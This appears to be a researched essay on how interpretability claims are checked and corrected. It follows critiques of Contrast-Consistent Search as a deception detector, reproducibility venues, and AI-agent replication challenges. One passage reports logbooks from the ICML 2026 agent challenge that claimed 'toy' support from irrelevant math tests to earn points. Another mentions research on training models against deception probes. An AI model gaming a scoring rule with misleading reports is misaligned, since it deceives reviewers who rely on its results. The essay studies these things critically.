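Emmons's own post, from May 2023, used a comparison that Burns and colleagues had already published, so it needed no new experiments. CCS had a mean accuracy of 71.2%. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most, reached 69.2% when applied to the differences between paired texts. Emmons concluded that most of CCS's accuracy came from using pairs and that the new loss added little.

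He also explained why such different methods might agree. If X and Y are the scores of the two texts in a pair, and each averages zero, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY]$$

PCA finds the direction that maximizes this variance. The first two terms grow when scores are extreme, which resembles confidence. The last term increases the total when the scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. If the scores are always 1 and −1, in either order, the variance is 4, and if they are always equal, it is 0. PCA therefore favors roughly the same properties as the CCS loss. One reader later wrote that this post had reduced their enthusiasm for CCS more than any other.

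In *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (August 2023), Angsten and Hays pointed out that all the original experiments used balanced sets of true and false answers, and showed that the method can fail on an unbalanced set. Balancing a dataset requires knowing the answers, so the method may have depended on labels after all.

### The papers

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, a preprint dated 30 June, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tried CCS on LLaMA 30b, an open model from Meta. They used pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In one layer, the average probability was 0.990 for sentences without a negation and 0.012 for sentences with one. The probes had learned to detect the word "not". The third step of the method should have prevented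 this.

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that consistency could never be enough to identify a probe for truth. The probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed add up to one, just as the probabilities of true and false do. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would therefore pass the consistency test. Requiring probes to satisfy more rules of probability would exclude some of these alternatives, but many would remain.

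The argument in *Still no lie detector for LLMs* is stronger than its experiment. A commenter on the forum version objected that a model's middle layers seem to handle abstract ideas better than the late layers used in the tests. Roger had recommended intermediate layers for models of this type three months earlier. The preprint does not cite his post or Emmons's, and the low accuracy it reports may partly reflect the choice of layers.

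Some researchers were still trying to repair the method. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, a 2023 ICML workshop paper, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang investigated why it did poorly on models that write text one word at a time, and replicated an earlier improvement.

The most general refutation came in December 2023 from a team mostly at Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss is compatible with any way of sorting questions into two groups. Let h be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for the rest, and choose a probe with

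$$p^+ = h, \qquad p^- = 1 - h$$

The two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero, so the loss is zero. This is true whether h records the right answer, the first letter of the question or a coin toss. A second theorem shows that, with a small correction to the formula, any probe has a counterpart that has the same loss but sorts the questions arbitrarily.

The theorems do not show that training will find such a probe, or that a simple probe can represent it, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They took pairs of texts that called a film review positive or negative, and randomly added "Banana" to half the pairs and "Shed" to the rest. Many of the CCS probes then sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word, while accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%. PCA also mostly found the added word.

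This result puzzled a reader of the forum post in which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues presented the paper. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so a probe that detected "Banana" would give them equal probabilities and have a high loss. In the comments, the reader learned that the probe detects a combination of the added word and the label:

| Added word | p⁺ (text says "positive") | p⁻ (text says "negative") | Loss |
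|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The normalisation in the third step removes the label when it appears alone, but does not always remove this combination. This follows from the theorem, though the explanation is clearer in the comment than in the paper.

More realistic distractions had similar effects. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the reviewer's. In a subtler test, the text explained that Alice always gave wrong answers about companies, and almost half the CCS probes matched her answers, though PCA mostly did not. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes in the first test may have detected only whether the word Alice used matched the label, rather than what she believed.

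The papers went further than the posts by giving reasons to expect CCS to fail in principle and by showing what the probes learned instead. But the unreviewed posts had already undermined the two main arguments for CCS, that truth-like features are rare and that the special loss makes the method work. Farquhar and colleagues cite Huben, Roger and Emmons, adopt Roger's random probes as a baseline, and report results that largely agree with Emmons's.

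### When a lab corrects the record

Farquhar and colleagues wrote in their forum post that they had been excited about CCS and had spent a lot of time trying to build a deception detector with it. They now thought it more than 95% likely that CCS would not directly help to align AI, and 70% likely that the wider family of methods that look for consistency without labels would not either.

They also described a failed attempt to show that CCS could pick up the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance. The results were inconsistent, and they thought it moderately likely that their code had a bug. Most of them still gave their hypothesis a probability of 90% to 95%. Conference papers rarely include such details, although these would help anyone planning a similar experiment.

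AI companies also publish much of their interpretability research on their own websites, where they can add a correction within hours. Their staff can recheck results on closed models. Lan and colleagues note that work from leading experts benefits from rigorous internal checks that most researchers lack. However, a company can keep checks with unflattering results private. It can also change a web page without preserving the old version, whereas preprint servers keep every version. Critics can respond in the outside commentaries that Anthropic publishes beside the original research, but the company presumably chooses who writes them.

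Google DeepMind had little to lose by rejecting a method that another group had invented. A company has a stronger reason to stay quiet about flaws in its own favourite methods, so Google DeepMind's discouraging 2025 post on sparse autoencoders is a better test of whether labs correct themselves.

### How forums compare with other venues

The dates show the forums' main advantage:

| Correction | Date | Months after the claim | Where it appeared |
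|---|---|---|---|
| Roger | March 2023 | 3 | Forum |
| Emmons | May 2023 | 5 | Forum |
| Levinstein and Herrmann | June 2023 | 6 | Preprint and forum, then a journal |
| Angsten and Hays | August 2023 | 8 | Forum |
| Farquhar and colleagues | December 2023 | 12 | Preprint and forum |

The correction came after three months, compared with ten in the dispute over group operations. CCS may be an unusually favourable case, because so many people wanted to use it. The person who curated Farquhar and colleagues' post commented that they knew of dozens of people who had wanted to start research in this direction within the previous year or two. A claim that interests fewer people might never attract critics like Roger or Emmons.

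Independent review is weaker but still happens. Emmons thanked seven people for feedback on his draft, including Burns and Farquhar, and few conference papers get reviewers who know the subject so well. But Emmons needed the right contacts. A student outside the community would probably have had to post first and hope that someone competent commented.

The records are also hard to find. Lan and colleagues give an example about the GPT-2 circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary. In a LessWrong comment, a researcher reported that testing the circuit with a different method recovered only a fraction of the effect, but was unsure what the numbers meant. Someone has probably answered the question since, but a newcomer would have trouble finding out. In another example, Samuel Marks remarked during a Twitter argument about sparse autoencoders trained on random networks that "this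 experiment has been done at least 3 times!"

People who post corrections on forums get credit mainly from those who already read the forums. Levinstein and Herrmann's paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. The University of Illinois' *Recent Publications* lists it among its philosophers' work, along with a 2025 article in which the pair proposed standards for attributing beliefs to language models. Lie-detection researchers still cite the 2023 paper, for example in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* also cites what appears to be a forum post, so posts can enter the formal literature. Nobody seems to have counted how often they do.

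Forums work best when the criticised authors want to reply. Roger's post has a reply from one of the method's authors on the same page, which most conference papers lack. But authors don't have to reply, and in *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, Roe doubts that comment sections are enough, since an author with 50 papers cannot be expected to respond to every critique.

### "Digital frontier justice"

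Schaeffer and colleagues call the correction of research on blogs and social media "digital frontier justice". They object that these disputes involve personal attacks, favor people with large followings, and exclude researchers who do not use the platform. A flawed paper also has the authority of peer review, which the criticism lacks, so researchers can dismiss a valid objection to their work and wait for people to lose interest. An unfounded accusation can also damage the reputation of someone whose work was sound.

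The opposing view is that science has always advanced through open argument, and that a formal process would mostly slow it down. Lan and colleagues partly agree. They think forum comments, blog posts and private messages already work as continuous reviewing, and they want to organise it better. The reader who told Roe that important results attract critics anyway took a similar view.

The history of CCS mostly supports the defenders of open comment. The critics were polite, the original authors engaged with them, and later work confirmed the main objections. There is some evidence that attention follows reputation. The Google DeepMind post was curated, while Angsten and Hays's seems to have scored only 6 on the Alignment Forum. But the comparison is unfair to readers, who may have preferred the Google DeepMind post for its two theorems and much broader set of experiments.

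The complaint about frontier justice is more convincing for Twitter than for LessWrong, where people can write at length and include equations and code. But if Roger and his critic had disagreed about whether CCS worked at all, the forum would have had no way to settle it. Karma measures what readers like, so a respected user's confident error could easily outscore a stranger's correct objection.

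### A platform for critiques and partial results

Lan and colleagues propose a website where researchers could post material that does not fit into a paper, such as a replication, a negative result or an objection to one graph. They would share code and data in repositories, and others could continue unfinished experiments. Some pages would cover a claim instead of a paper and collect all the evidence for and against it. Readers could choose to see only comments from verified experts, who could remain anonymous.

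If there had been a page on whether CCS finds a model's beliefs, Levinstein and Herrmann would have seen Roger's advice about layers before they ran their tests. The page could also have included the warning about the buggy code.

The platform would record which claims depend on which others. If someone showed that an assumption was false, software would mark the claims that relied on it as dubious and alert the people following them. This could prevent a lot of wasted work, but a mistaken correction would spread just as fast. If the software had treated the near-chance accuracy on LLaMA as decisive, it might have downgraded other results because of a questionable choice of layers. Lan and colleagues want people to make the final judgement, which brings back the problem of finding enough qualified volunteers.

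They admit that checking other people's papers currently brings little prestige. To address this, they propose a public profile showing a user's reviews, replications and small contributions, similar to the profiles on GitHub, where programmers share code, and Stack Overflow, where they answer each other's questions. They suggest the profile could serve as a résumé if that becomes an accepted standard. Users who stay fully anonymous would have no profile to show.

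The invented figures from the earlier payoff calculation illustrate how valuable such a profile would need to be. Suppose a researcher has already found an error, needs three more weeks to write it up, and treats the risk of giving offence as equivalent to losing one week's work. Publication on the platform is practically certain, so an entry would have to be worth more than four weeks' work to the researcher's career to be better than staying silent. A conference submission has a 40% chance of leading to a publication worth 25 weeks, so an entry would have to be worth more than ten weeks to be the better choice.

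Beginners and outsiders have the most to gain, since they lack the karma and contacts that make people read a forum post. Established critics already have an audience, and the authors they criticise would mostly get extra work. Readers would benefit whether or not they contributed, so many probably wouldn't contribute.

The platform has no users yet. Lan and colleagues plan to test the idea, possibly through surveys and workshops, but employers and fellowship programmes have more influence over whether a profile is worth having. Anthropic already accepts fellows without published papers, so it could start by asking applicants for corrections they have written.

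## Reproducibility challenges, from student projects to AI agents

Researchers who have checked someone else's paper but have no new discovery of their own can submit their results to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC). Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, started it as a small experiment at ICLR in 2018. Participants picked a published paper, tried to reproduce it and reported their results.

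The early editions were most useful as training. The University of Amsterdam built a course called FACT AI around the challenge. Taking part added almost no extra work for its students, since they had to do a project anyway.

According to the organisers' history on the blog of NeurIPS, the best submissions did more than declare a paper reproducible or not. They tested individual claims, tried them in new settings and explained where they stopped working. The organisers also recognised that the usual demand for novelty gives researchers little reason to do this, so they raised the rewards in steps:

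| Year | Step | What authors gained |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Challenge at ICLR | Practice, and a report of what they found |
| Early editions | Publication in *ReScience*, a journal for reproductions in computational science | A journal article |
| 2022 | Posters at NeurIPS, alongside the conference papers | An audience of machine learning researchers |
| 2023 | Publication in TMLR instead of *ReScience* | An article in a better-known machine learning journal |
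| 2025 | One-day conference at Princeton University | Talks and posters at an event of their own |
| 2026 | Official track at NeurIPS | A place on the programme of a major conference |

The invented figures from the earlier calculation show why a journal alone might not be enough. Suppose TMLR raises a correction's chance of publication from 0.4 to 0.6. The correction's expected net value rises from −2 to 0.6 × 25 − 12 = 3, still below the new method's 9. To match the new method, a published correction would have to be worth 35 weeks of work to its author's career instead of 25. The conference and the NeurIPS track are attempts to raise that value, though nobody seems to have measured whether publishing there impresses employers.

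At Princeton, MLRC scheduled three hours for four keynote speakers, but only half an hour for talks on the accepted papers and 45 minutes for their posters. Soumith Chintala, a founder of PyTorch, which many researchers use to build neural networks, called his keynote "Reproducibility Is a Heroic Act: Not Efficient, Not Legal, Not Credited". In Sydney, the poster session will last three hours.

### The procedure for 2026

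NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* makes TMLR responsible for nearly all of the reviewing. A study has to pass through four stages:

1. The authors submit it to TMLR.
2. TMLR accepts it, with minor revisions at most, and gives it a reproducibility certification, a label that appears with the paper.
3. The authors propose it for MLRC, or one of TMLR's area chairs does.
4. The MLRC committee checks that it fits the track and decides whether the authors give a talk or only show a poster.

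For this year's track, TMLR had to reach its decision between 20 June 2025 and 30 September 2026. The authors are due to present in Sydney on 10 December.

Journal review helps critics because they can answer objections and revise at their own pace, and they keep the publication even if the committee turns them down. But they still depend on TMLR's reviewers, who can also be indifferent to corrections.

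MLRC papers do not enter the NeurIPS proceedings. An author can list a TMLR article and a presentation at NeurIPS, but not a NeurIPS paper, and a hiring committee may care about the difference. The MLRC track is also less visible than the Journal Track, because its 16 papers appear only in Sydney, while NeurIPS is presenting the Journal Track's 64 TMLR papers across Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. No paper can be in both tracks, so reproducibility studies make up a fifth of the 80 TMLR papers at the conference.

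The certification is ambiguous because TMLR also gives it to papers that correct nothing. On 8 June 2025, TMLR (2025) announced it for a check on SLICE, a method for explaining image classifiers, and for NeoBERT, a new language model. A week later, TMLR gave it to three more papers, including a check on a type of concept bottleneck model, which predicts through concepts that people can name, and a paper on a faster version of t-SNE, a technique for plotting complicated data in two dimensions. Someone who sees only the certification on a CV therefore can't tell whether the researcher tested another team's claim.

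### Claims that are out of scope

Submissions to MLRC 2026 must concern papers that top machine learning conferences or journals have published since 2025. Most of the disputed interpretability claims described so far would not qualify. ROME, the GPT-2 circuit, the first two accounts of group operations and Contrast-Consistent Search are too old. Lindsey's experiments on Claude are recent enough, but Anthropic published them itself. The study of superposition and adversarial attacks qualifies because it appeared at ICML in 2026.

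The date limit is a reasonable way to direct effort towards claims that people are still deciding whether to build on. The restriction to conferences and journals is harder to defend for interpretability, where influential results appear on forums and company websites without peer review. Those results probably need checking more than peer-reviewed ones.

The rule applies to MLRC but not to the journal TMLR, so a critic of an older or unreviewed claim could still publish there. The critic would miss out on the official track, which the organisers created as an extra reward.

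The schedule also makes quick corrections harder. NeurIPS advised authors to declare their interest by 4 June if they wanted a decision by the end of September. Someone who began checking an ICML paper at the conference in July had little chance of meeting this year's deadline. The correction could still appear in TMLR as soon as it was ready, but the authors would have to hope for another track in 2027.

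### Interpretability in the accepted papers

Judging by their titles, four of the 16 papers that NeurIPS accepted for MLRC 2026 are about interpretability, or five under a looser definition that includes a paper on explaining visual biases through keywords. Two of the four test the same original paper, so the four re-examine only three original papers in total.

That paper is *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, from ICLR 2025. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a standard building block of neural networks. Most MLPs apply a function such as ReLU to each neuron, which makes it hard to work out from the weights alone, the numbers fixed by training, how the inputs will interact. Researchers usually run many examples through the network and study the activations instead. A bilinear MLP has no such function. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, so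 any output has the form

$$y = \sum_{i,j} B_{ij}\,x_i x_j$$

where the table B depends only on the weights. Take a single neuron with the sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Its output is

$$(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$$

The table has 1 for the first input paired with itself, −1 for the second paired with itself, and 0 for the two paired together. A researcher can see without any data that a large first input raises the output and a large second input lowers it. With ReLU, no single table would work because the formula changes whenever a neuron switches on or off.

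The paper reports that bilinear MLPs perform competitively, which matters because an easily explained network is of little use if it works badly. Two teams with no authors in common have re-tested it, and one of them, Erlich, Ben Zion and Shashoua, won an Outstanding Paper Award from MLRC. Two other accepted studies re-test FACTER, a fairness method, but they share an author, Clara Rus, so they are less independent than the two bilinear MLP studies.

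Another of the four revisits *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025). CLIP is a model that relates images to text. A sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct CLIP's activations accurately while using few features at a time. These aims conflict because activating more features improves the reconstruction but gives a person more to interpret. Zaigrajew and colleagues designed a hierarchical version because they thought existing methods handled this conflict too rigidly. The fourth study re-tests a method that trains CLIP further on images altered to mislead it, with the aim of making its decisions easier to interpret.

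TMLR published several similar studies in 2025. One was the check on vision transformers whose authors had to work from an out-of-date notebook. Two others examined a 2024 paper by Ortu and colleagues on how language models handle prompts that contradict a fact they have learned. If a user writes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then asks where it is, the model can copy "Rome" or recall "Paris". Ortu and colleagues had identified particular attention heads, small units that move information between words, as specialized for recalling the fact.

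Wiegman and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that strengthening several of these heads at once could improve factual accuracy by more than their separate effects suggested. Weakening the heads that copy from the prompt improved it further. The team proposed that the supposed recall heads instead regulate copying. On this account, the heads make the model less likely to repeat "Rome", but would have made it more likely to repeat "Paris" if the prompt had said that.

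Both explanations predict that stronger heads will produce more correct answers when the prompt is false. They differ when the prompt is true, because a head that only recalled facts should not promote copying. This corrects the original interpretation of a result that still holds, and rerunning the original code would not have revealed the error. TMLR (2025) also certified the other study of the same paper, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* by Campregher and colleagues.

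Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch received an MLRC Outstanding Paper Award for their refutation of the ICLR paper on min-p sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues had used this critique as the sample submission for their proposed "Refutations and Critiques" track. A refutation can therefore reach NeurIPS without that track. But this one took an experienced critic to write, and publishing through MLRC does not give readers of the ICLR paper the direct link to the critique that the proposal called for.

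### AI agents that audit code

MLRC gave its Best Paper Award to *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built a system called AuditOwl and ran it on 100 randomly chosen experimental papers from the NeurIPS 2025 main track. An AI agent compared each paper with its code to find discrepancies. A separate pass then tried to refute each finding, to remove false alarms.

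The system could retrieve code for only 87 of the papers. In those, it reported 609 discrepancies and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. Most of the discrepancies were missing code or differences between what the paper described and what the code did. For just 8% of papers, the system could find the code behind every result it traced.

Eleven machine learning researchers then examined 120 of the findings and judged two (1.7%) incorrect and another ten trivial. At that rate, people would waste little time on false alarms. The review did not measure how many errors AuditOwl missed, which would require testing it on papers whose errors researchers already knew.

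Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *ReproRepo*. They collected complaints people posted about the code of 1,149 papers and checked whether agents could find the same problems without running any code. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, raised at least one related problem for about 90% of the papers. That standard is lenient, because an agent needs only one match per paper and can improve its chances by listing many suspicions. The agents were worse at identifying exactly where a problem was.

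Audits of this kind could be very useful for interpretability. The bug in ROME was a mismatch between code and equations, and an agent that compares the two line by line does not need a suspicious result to prompt it. But finding a mismatch is not enough to correct a paper, because someone has to rerun the experiment to learn whether it matters. Second Look found a mismatch in the study of adversarial attacks, and the main conclusions still held.

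*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes applying this approach to mechanistic interpretability. It argues that reviews based only on the written paper limit rigour, and that research should be evaluated by executing it.

### The ICML challenge of summer 2026

The largest trial of AI agents as replicators ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, organised it with AlphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's guide for the agents, gave them the goal of reproducing the major claims of every paper at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

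Participants chose a paper, had a coding agent work on it and published a "logbook" recording the experiments for each claim. An AI judge read the logbook and gave each claim one of four verdicts: verified, falsified, toy (tested only on a small scale) or inconclusive. According to ICML 2026 Agent Repro (2026), the organisers offered $4,000 in computing credit as prizes, including $2,000 for first place and $500 for the best falsification or negative result. They planned to check the winners' logbooks themselves.

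Abubakar Abid of Hugging Face reported the results. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, counted 1,221 participants and 6,816 logbooks, covering 2,226 papers:

| Result | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 (11%) |

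A paper can appear in more than one row. Many of the remaining claims were inconclusive because the authors had not released the necessary material or the agents had run only small tests.

The 23% can't be read as the share of ICML papers that contain a false claim, because participants chose which papers to examine and an AI judge decided the verdicts. People who reviewed falsifications found that some were wrong. The 51% is equally hard to interpret, because a paper counts towards it even if only one easy claim was verified and its main claim was not tested.

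Still, the agents found real errors, which is impressive for an effort that lasted 19 days. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness and a loss function that differed between a paper's theory and its code. In another case, padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equally long for processing, had distorted an evaluation. Shorter experiments had missed some counterexamples that appeared only after long runs. Authors whom the organisers contacted had confirmed several findings and started to make corrections.

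### What the points rewarded

A verified or falsified claim earned two points, a toy result one, and an inconclusive result nothing. If V, F and T are the numbers of verified, falsified and toy results, then

$$\text{points} = 2(V + F) + T$$

ProCreations, who came second on the leaderboard, posted about it on Hugging Face, and a commenter there recounted the totals:

| | Leader | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
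| Logbooks | 363 | 352 |
| Verified | 1,770 | 1,614 |
| Falsified | 160 | 267 |
| Toy | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive | 8 | 18 |
| Points | 3,863 | 3,805 |

The leader's total is 2 × (1,770 + 160) + 3 = 3,863. Unlike the bounty offered on LessWrong, the formula awards the same amount for confirming a claim as for refuting it, so an agent's owner had no financial reason to prefer either result, apart from the separate prize for falsifications.

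The formula also rewards volume. The leader published 363 logbooks in 19 days, an average of one every 75 minutes around the clock, and about 100 claims a day. Agents are much faster than people, but nobody could have read that many logbooks closely before publishing them. The two leading participants produced over a tenth of all the logbooks in the challenge.

Difficult claims earned no more credit than easy ones, so checking a formula counted as much as retraining a large model. The runner-up had 107 more falsifications than the winner but lost because more of the claims in their logbooks ended as toy or inconclusive results.

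Awarding one point for a toy result and none for an inconclusive one created another problem. An agent that reported it could not test a claim scored nothing, so its owner had a reason to submit an experiment, even an irrelevant one.

In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena examined a paper about running language models on very long texts. One of the paper's claims was that its method needed about six times less memory at a certain stage of processing. JIghomena gave ten mathematics problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model that does not use the method, and it got 30% of them right. JIghomena described this result as "directionally consistent" with the memory claim and with another about the method's design, estimated that the logbook had earned two toy points, and marked the other four claims inconclusive.

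Those answers contain no information about how much memory a different system uses. The two points were an estimate in the logbook, and the judge may have rejected them, but the rules made it worth trying for them.

The same participant, JIghomena, examined an interpretability paper about training a model against probes that detect deception. JIghomena gave Claude five mathematics problems, and Claude solved two. The experiment used no probes, training or activations, but in the logbook JIghomena still claimed a toy result for two of the five claims.

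The logbooks also reported that wrong answers were longer than right ones in the long-text experiment and shorter in the deception experiment. They presented both patterns as support for the papers' claims, so it is hard to see what result could have counted against those claims. Another *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* logbook used the same template and estimated four toy points.

These are extreme cases, and they had little effect at the top of the leaderboard, where the leader had only three toy results. A better rule would give points for a toy experiment only if its author had said in advance which outcome would contradict the claim.

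### When agents disagree

The commenter who recounted the leaderboard found 405 claims, from 240 papers, that had been verified in one logbook and falsified in another. Of the runner-up's 267 falsifications, 142 concerned claims that another participant's agent had verified.

One of them was a corollary (a result that follows from a theorem) about a parameter α, covering values up to and including 2/3. The runner-up's agent tested 2/3 itself in networks of 60 different widths. It found a local maximum at a point that should have been stable, and the judge accepted this as a falsification. Another participant's agent tested 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 at three widths, and the corollary held. It also saw a failure at 0.66 but attributed this to slow convergence, meaning the calculation had not run long enough. In this case, the judge marked the corollary as verified.

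The runner-up ran the better experiment. A claim about a range is false if it fails anywhere in that range, and the ends are an obvious place to look. If the falsification is right, the authors might only have to exclude the value 2/3, a small correction. A reader who saw only the verdict "falsified" could easily imagine a much more serious error.

The same AI model, GLM-5.2, judged every logbook. Its verdicts on these two were consistent, because it judged whether each logbook's evidence supported its conclusion, and the two logbooks contained different evidence. The verdicts are therefore more about the logbooks than the papers. To settle whether a claim is true, someone has to compare all the logbooks about it, but the scoring gave nobody a reason to do that.

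Interpretability papers would be especially difficult to judge this way. Suppose a paper claims that a probe can detect sentiment in a network's activations with 80% accuracy. An agent repeats the experiment, gets 80% and earns two points. If a second agent tried the same probe on a network with random weights and also got 80%, that would show the result means very little. But the claim as written would still be true, so the second agent would earn no more than the first for a far more useful experiment. Abid accepts that people still have to identify flawed assumptions and assess qualitative results, and much of the disagreement in interpretability is about those things.

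Agents help most with corrections that nobody would otherwise attempt, because a person can start an audit in a few minutes and read the result only if the agent finds a problem.

A logbook earns a certificate and perhaps some computing credit, which count for little in an academic career. But MLRC accepts replications done with AI tools, and its current scope includes papers from ICML 2026. A participant who confirmed a falsification by hand could therefore write it up for TMLR. They might also get to present it at NeurIPS if the conference repeats this year's track, which it calls an experiment.

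## Blog-post tracks and workshops

A correction may be too narrow for a conference paper, but its author may still want more credit than a forum thread gives. Blog-post tracks and workshops are two options in between. Blog-post tracks review posts and publish them under the name of a journal or conference. Workshops, usually one-day meetings attached to a large conference, accept papers of a few pages.

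### Comment articles in *Distill*

*Distill*, an online machine learning journal founded in 2016, specialised in clear explanations and interactive diagrams. In 2019 its editors tried what they called a discussion article. They invited researchers to comment on a recent paper, let its authors respond, and published everything together as *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019).

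The paper, by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, was about adversarial examples: images with changes too small for people to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. Researchers often treated these mistakes as bugs in the network. Ilyas and colleagues argued that they can come from features, patterns in the data that people cannot see but that really do help to tell one kind of object from another. Their main experiment had three steps:

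1. Train a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes.
2. Alter each photo slightly so that the network mistakes it for the next class on the list, and relabel it with that class. A photo of a dog gets the label "frog" although it still looks like a dog.
3. Train a new network on the relabelled photos and test it on ordinary ones.

The new network classified ordinary photos correctly more often than the 10% expected from guessing. Every training label looked wrong, so the network must have learned from the invisible alterations, which contained real information about frogs and the other classes.

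Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replicated this result and then found alterations for which it fails. The standard method changes the dog photo step by step until one network sees a frog. Nakkiran's method also makes sure that ten other networks, trained on the same photos, still see a dog. It minimises

$$L(f, x, \text{frog}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, \text{dog})$$

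where x is the altered photo, f is the network under attack, the other ten are f₁ to f₁₀, and L measures how far a network is from giving the stated answer. He tried both methods with a limit on the change to each pixel and with a limit on the total change:

| Limit and method | Alterations that fooled another network | New network's accuracy on ordinary photos | New network chose the next class instead |
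|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel, standard | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Each pixel, Nakkiran | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Total, standard | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Total, Nakkiran | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's alterations contained no hidden patterns for the new network to learn. The network instead learned from what people can see in the images, where dogs were labeled "frog", so it did worse than random guessing on ordinary photos.

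He concluded that some adversarial examples come from features and others are just bugs. Ilyas and his co-authors agreed in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They wrote that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, and promised to say so in their paper. They did not answer his objection that their formal definition was so loose that every dataset has hidden features.

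The comment narrowed a claim that many readers had taken from the paper's title, but it did not overturn the main finding. Nakkiran and another commenter, Gabriel Goh, had each reproduced the main experiment, although both were sceptical at first.

Schaeffer and colleagues report that Nakkiran's comment has only 2% as many citations as the original paper, and they blame the low visibility of venues like *Distill*. That is far below the rate of about 10% for economics replications. However, *Distill* also suggested citing the whole discussion under the names of all twelve participants, so some of the credit may have gone to the discussion as a whole. Researchers also have less reason to cite a correction that the original authors have accepted and promised to include in their own paper.

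*Distill* stopped taking submissions in July 2021. Its volunteer editors were exhausted, having often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early article. They had founded the journal hoping its name would earn academic credit for unusual kinds of work, but they no longer believed it would (Distill, 2021). In their experience, open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and conservative ones remained unconvinced. The editors did not measure this, but they had reason to hope for the opposite.

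### The ICLR blog-post track

Two months later, another group tried a version that took less work and had the backing of ICLR, a well-known conference. *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions*, by Bubeck, Dobre and colleagues, argued that competition for conference places tempts researchers to oversell their results. Blog posts are a good way to discuss a paper's limitations, but they count for little in a career, so mostly established researchers and large companies write them. The group proposed that ICLR review posts about earlier papers and host the best ones. Authors would write in a simple text format, to avoid the 100 or more hours that a *Distill* article could take.

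For the first edition, in 2022, ICLR accepted only posts about papers it had already published. A critic could have written about Contrast-Consistent Search once it had appeared there, but not about the first two accounts of group operations, which were ICML papers, or about Anthropic's experiments on Claude. Bloggers also had to declare that they had no conflict of interest, such as sharing an institution with the original authors or having worked with them in the previous three years.

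ICLR encouraged posts that pointed out shortcomings, but told authors not to "provide a value judgment on the paper". This rule is awkward for someone who has found that a paper's main claim is false. The track's founders wanted to prevent posts that set out to help or hurt particular people. They did not expect many bad-faith arguments, because a researcher who published one would lose credibility. That risk applies only to accepted posts, since anyone whose post is rejected can stay anonymous.

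The rules are now much looser. ICLR's *Call For Blogposts* for 2026 covers past work from any venue, general problems such as reproducibility, and research ideas that did not work out. It no longer forbids value judgments. Authors with a conflict of interest can take part if they declare it, and reviewers judge whether the post is critical and objective enough. This should help in interpretability, where many of the people best able to check a result have probably worked with its authors.

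Submitted posts are public from the start. According to ICLR's *A more open process*, each one automatically becomes an anonymous web page, which reviewers read before writing their reports on OpenReview.

ICLR's blog-post track is small, accepting 20 of just over 60 submissions in 2022 and 22 posts in 2024. Nobody seems to have counted how many posts re-examine interpretability claims, and none of the three that ICLR highlighted in 2024 was about interpretability. One of them explained the many implementation details of training a model on human feedback, which is useful to anyone attempting a replication.

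### Workshops

The field's main workshop began as the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop in 2024, moved to NeurIPS in 2025 and returned to ICML in 2026. The older BlackboxNLP workshop covers language model interpretability and runs each year alongside a natural language processing (NLP) conference. I Can't Believe It's Not Better collects failures from across machine learning, and the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP collects them from across NLP.

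| Workshop | Archival? | Replications and negative results |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | No | Negative results welcome in 2024 if rigorous |
| BlackboxNLP 2025 | Yes for full papers, no for two-page abstracts | No mention in the call |
| BlackboxNLP 2026 | Same as 2025 | Special track for reproducing established results |
| I Can't Believe It's Not Better | Some papers | Main subject |
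| Insights from Negative Results in NLP | Yes | Main subject |

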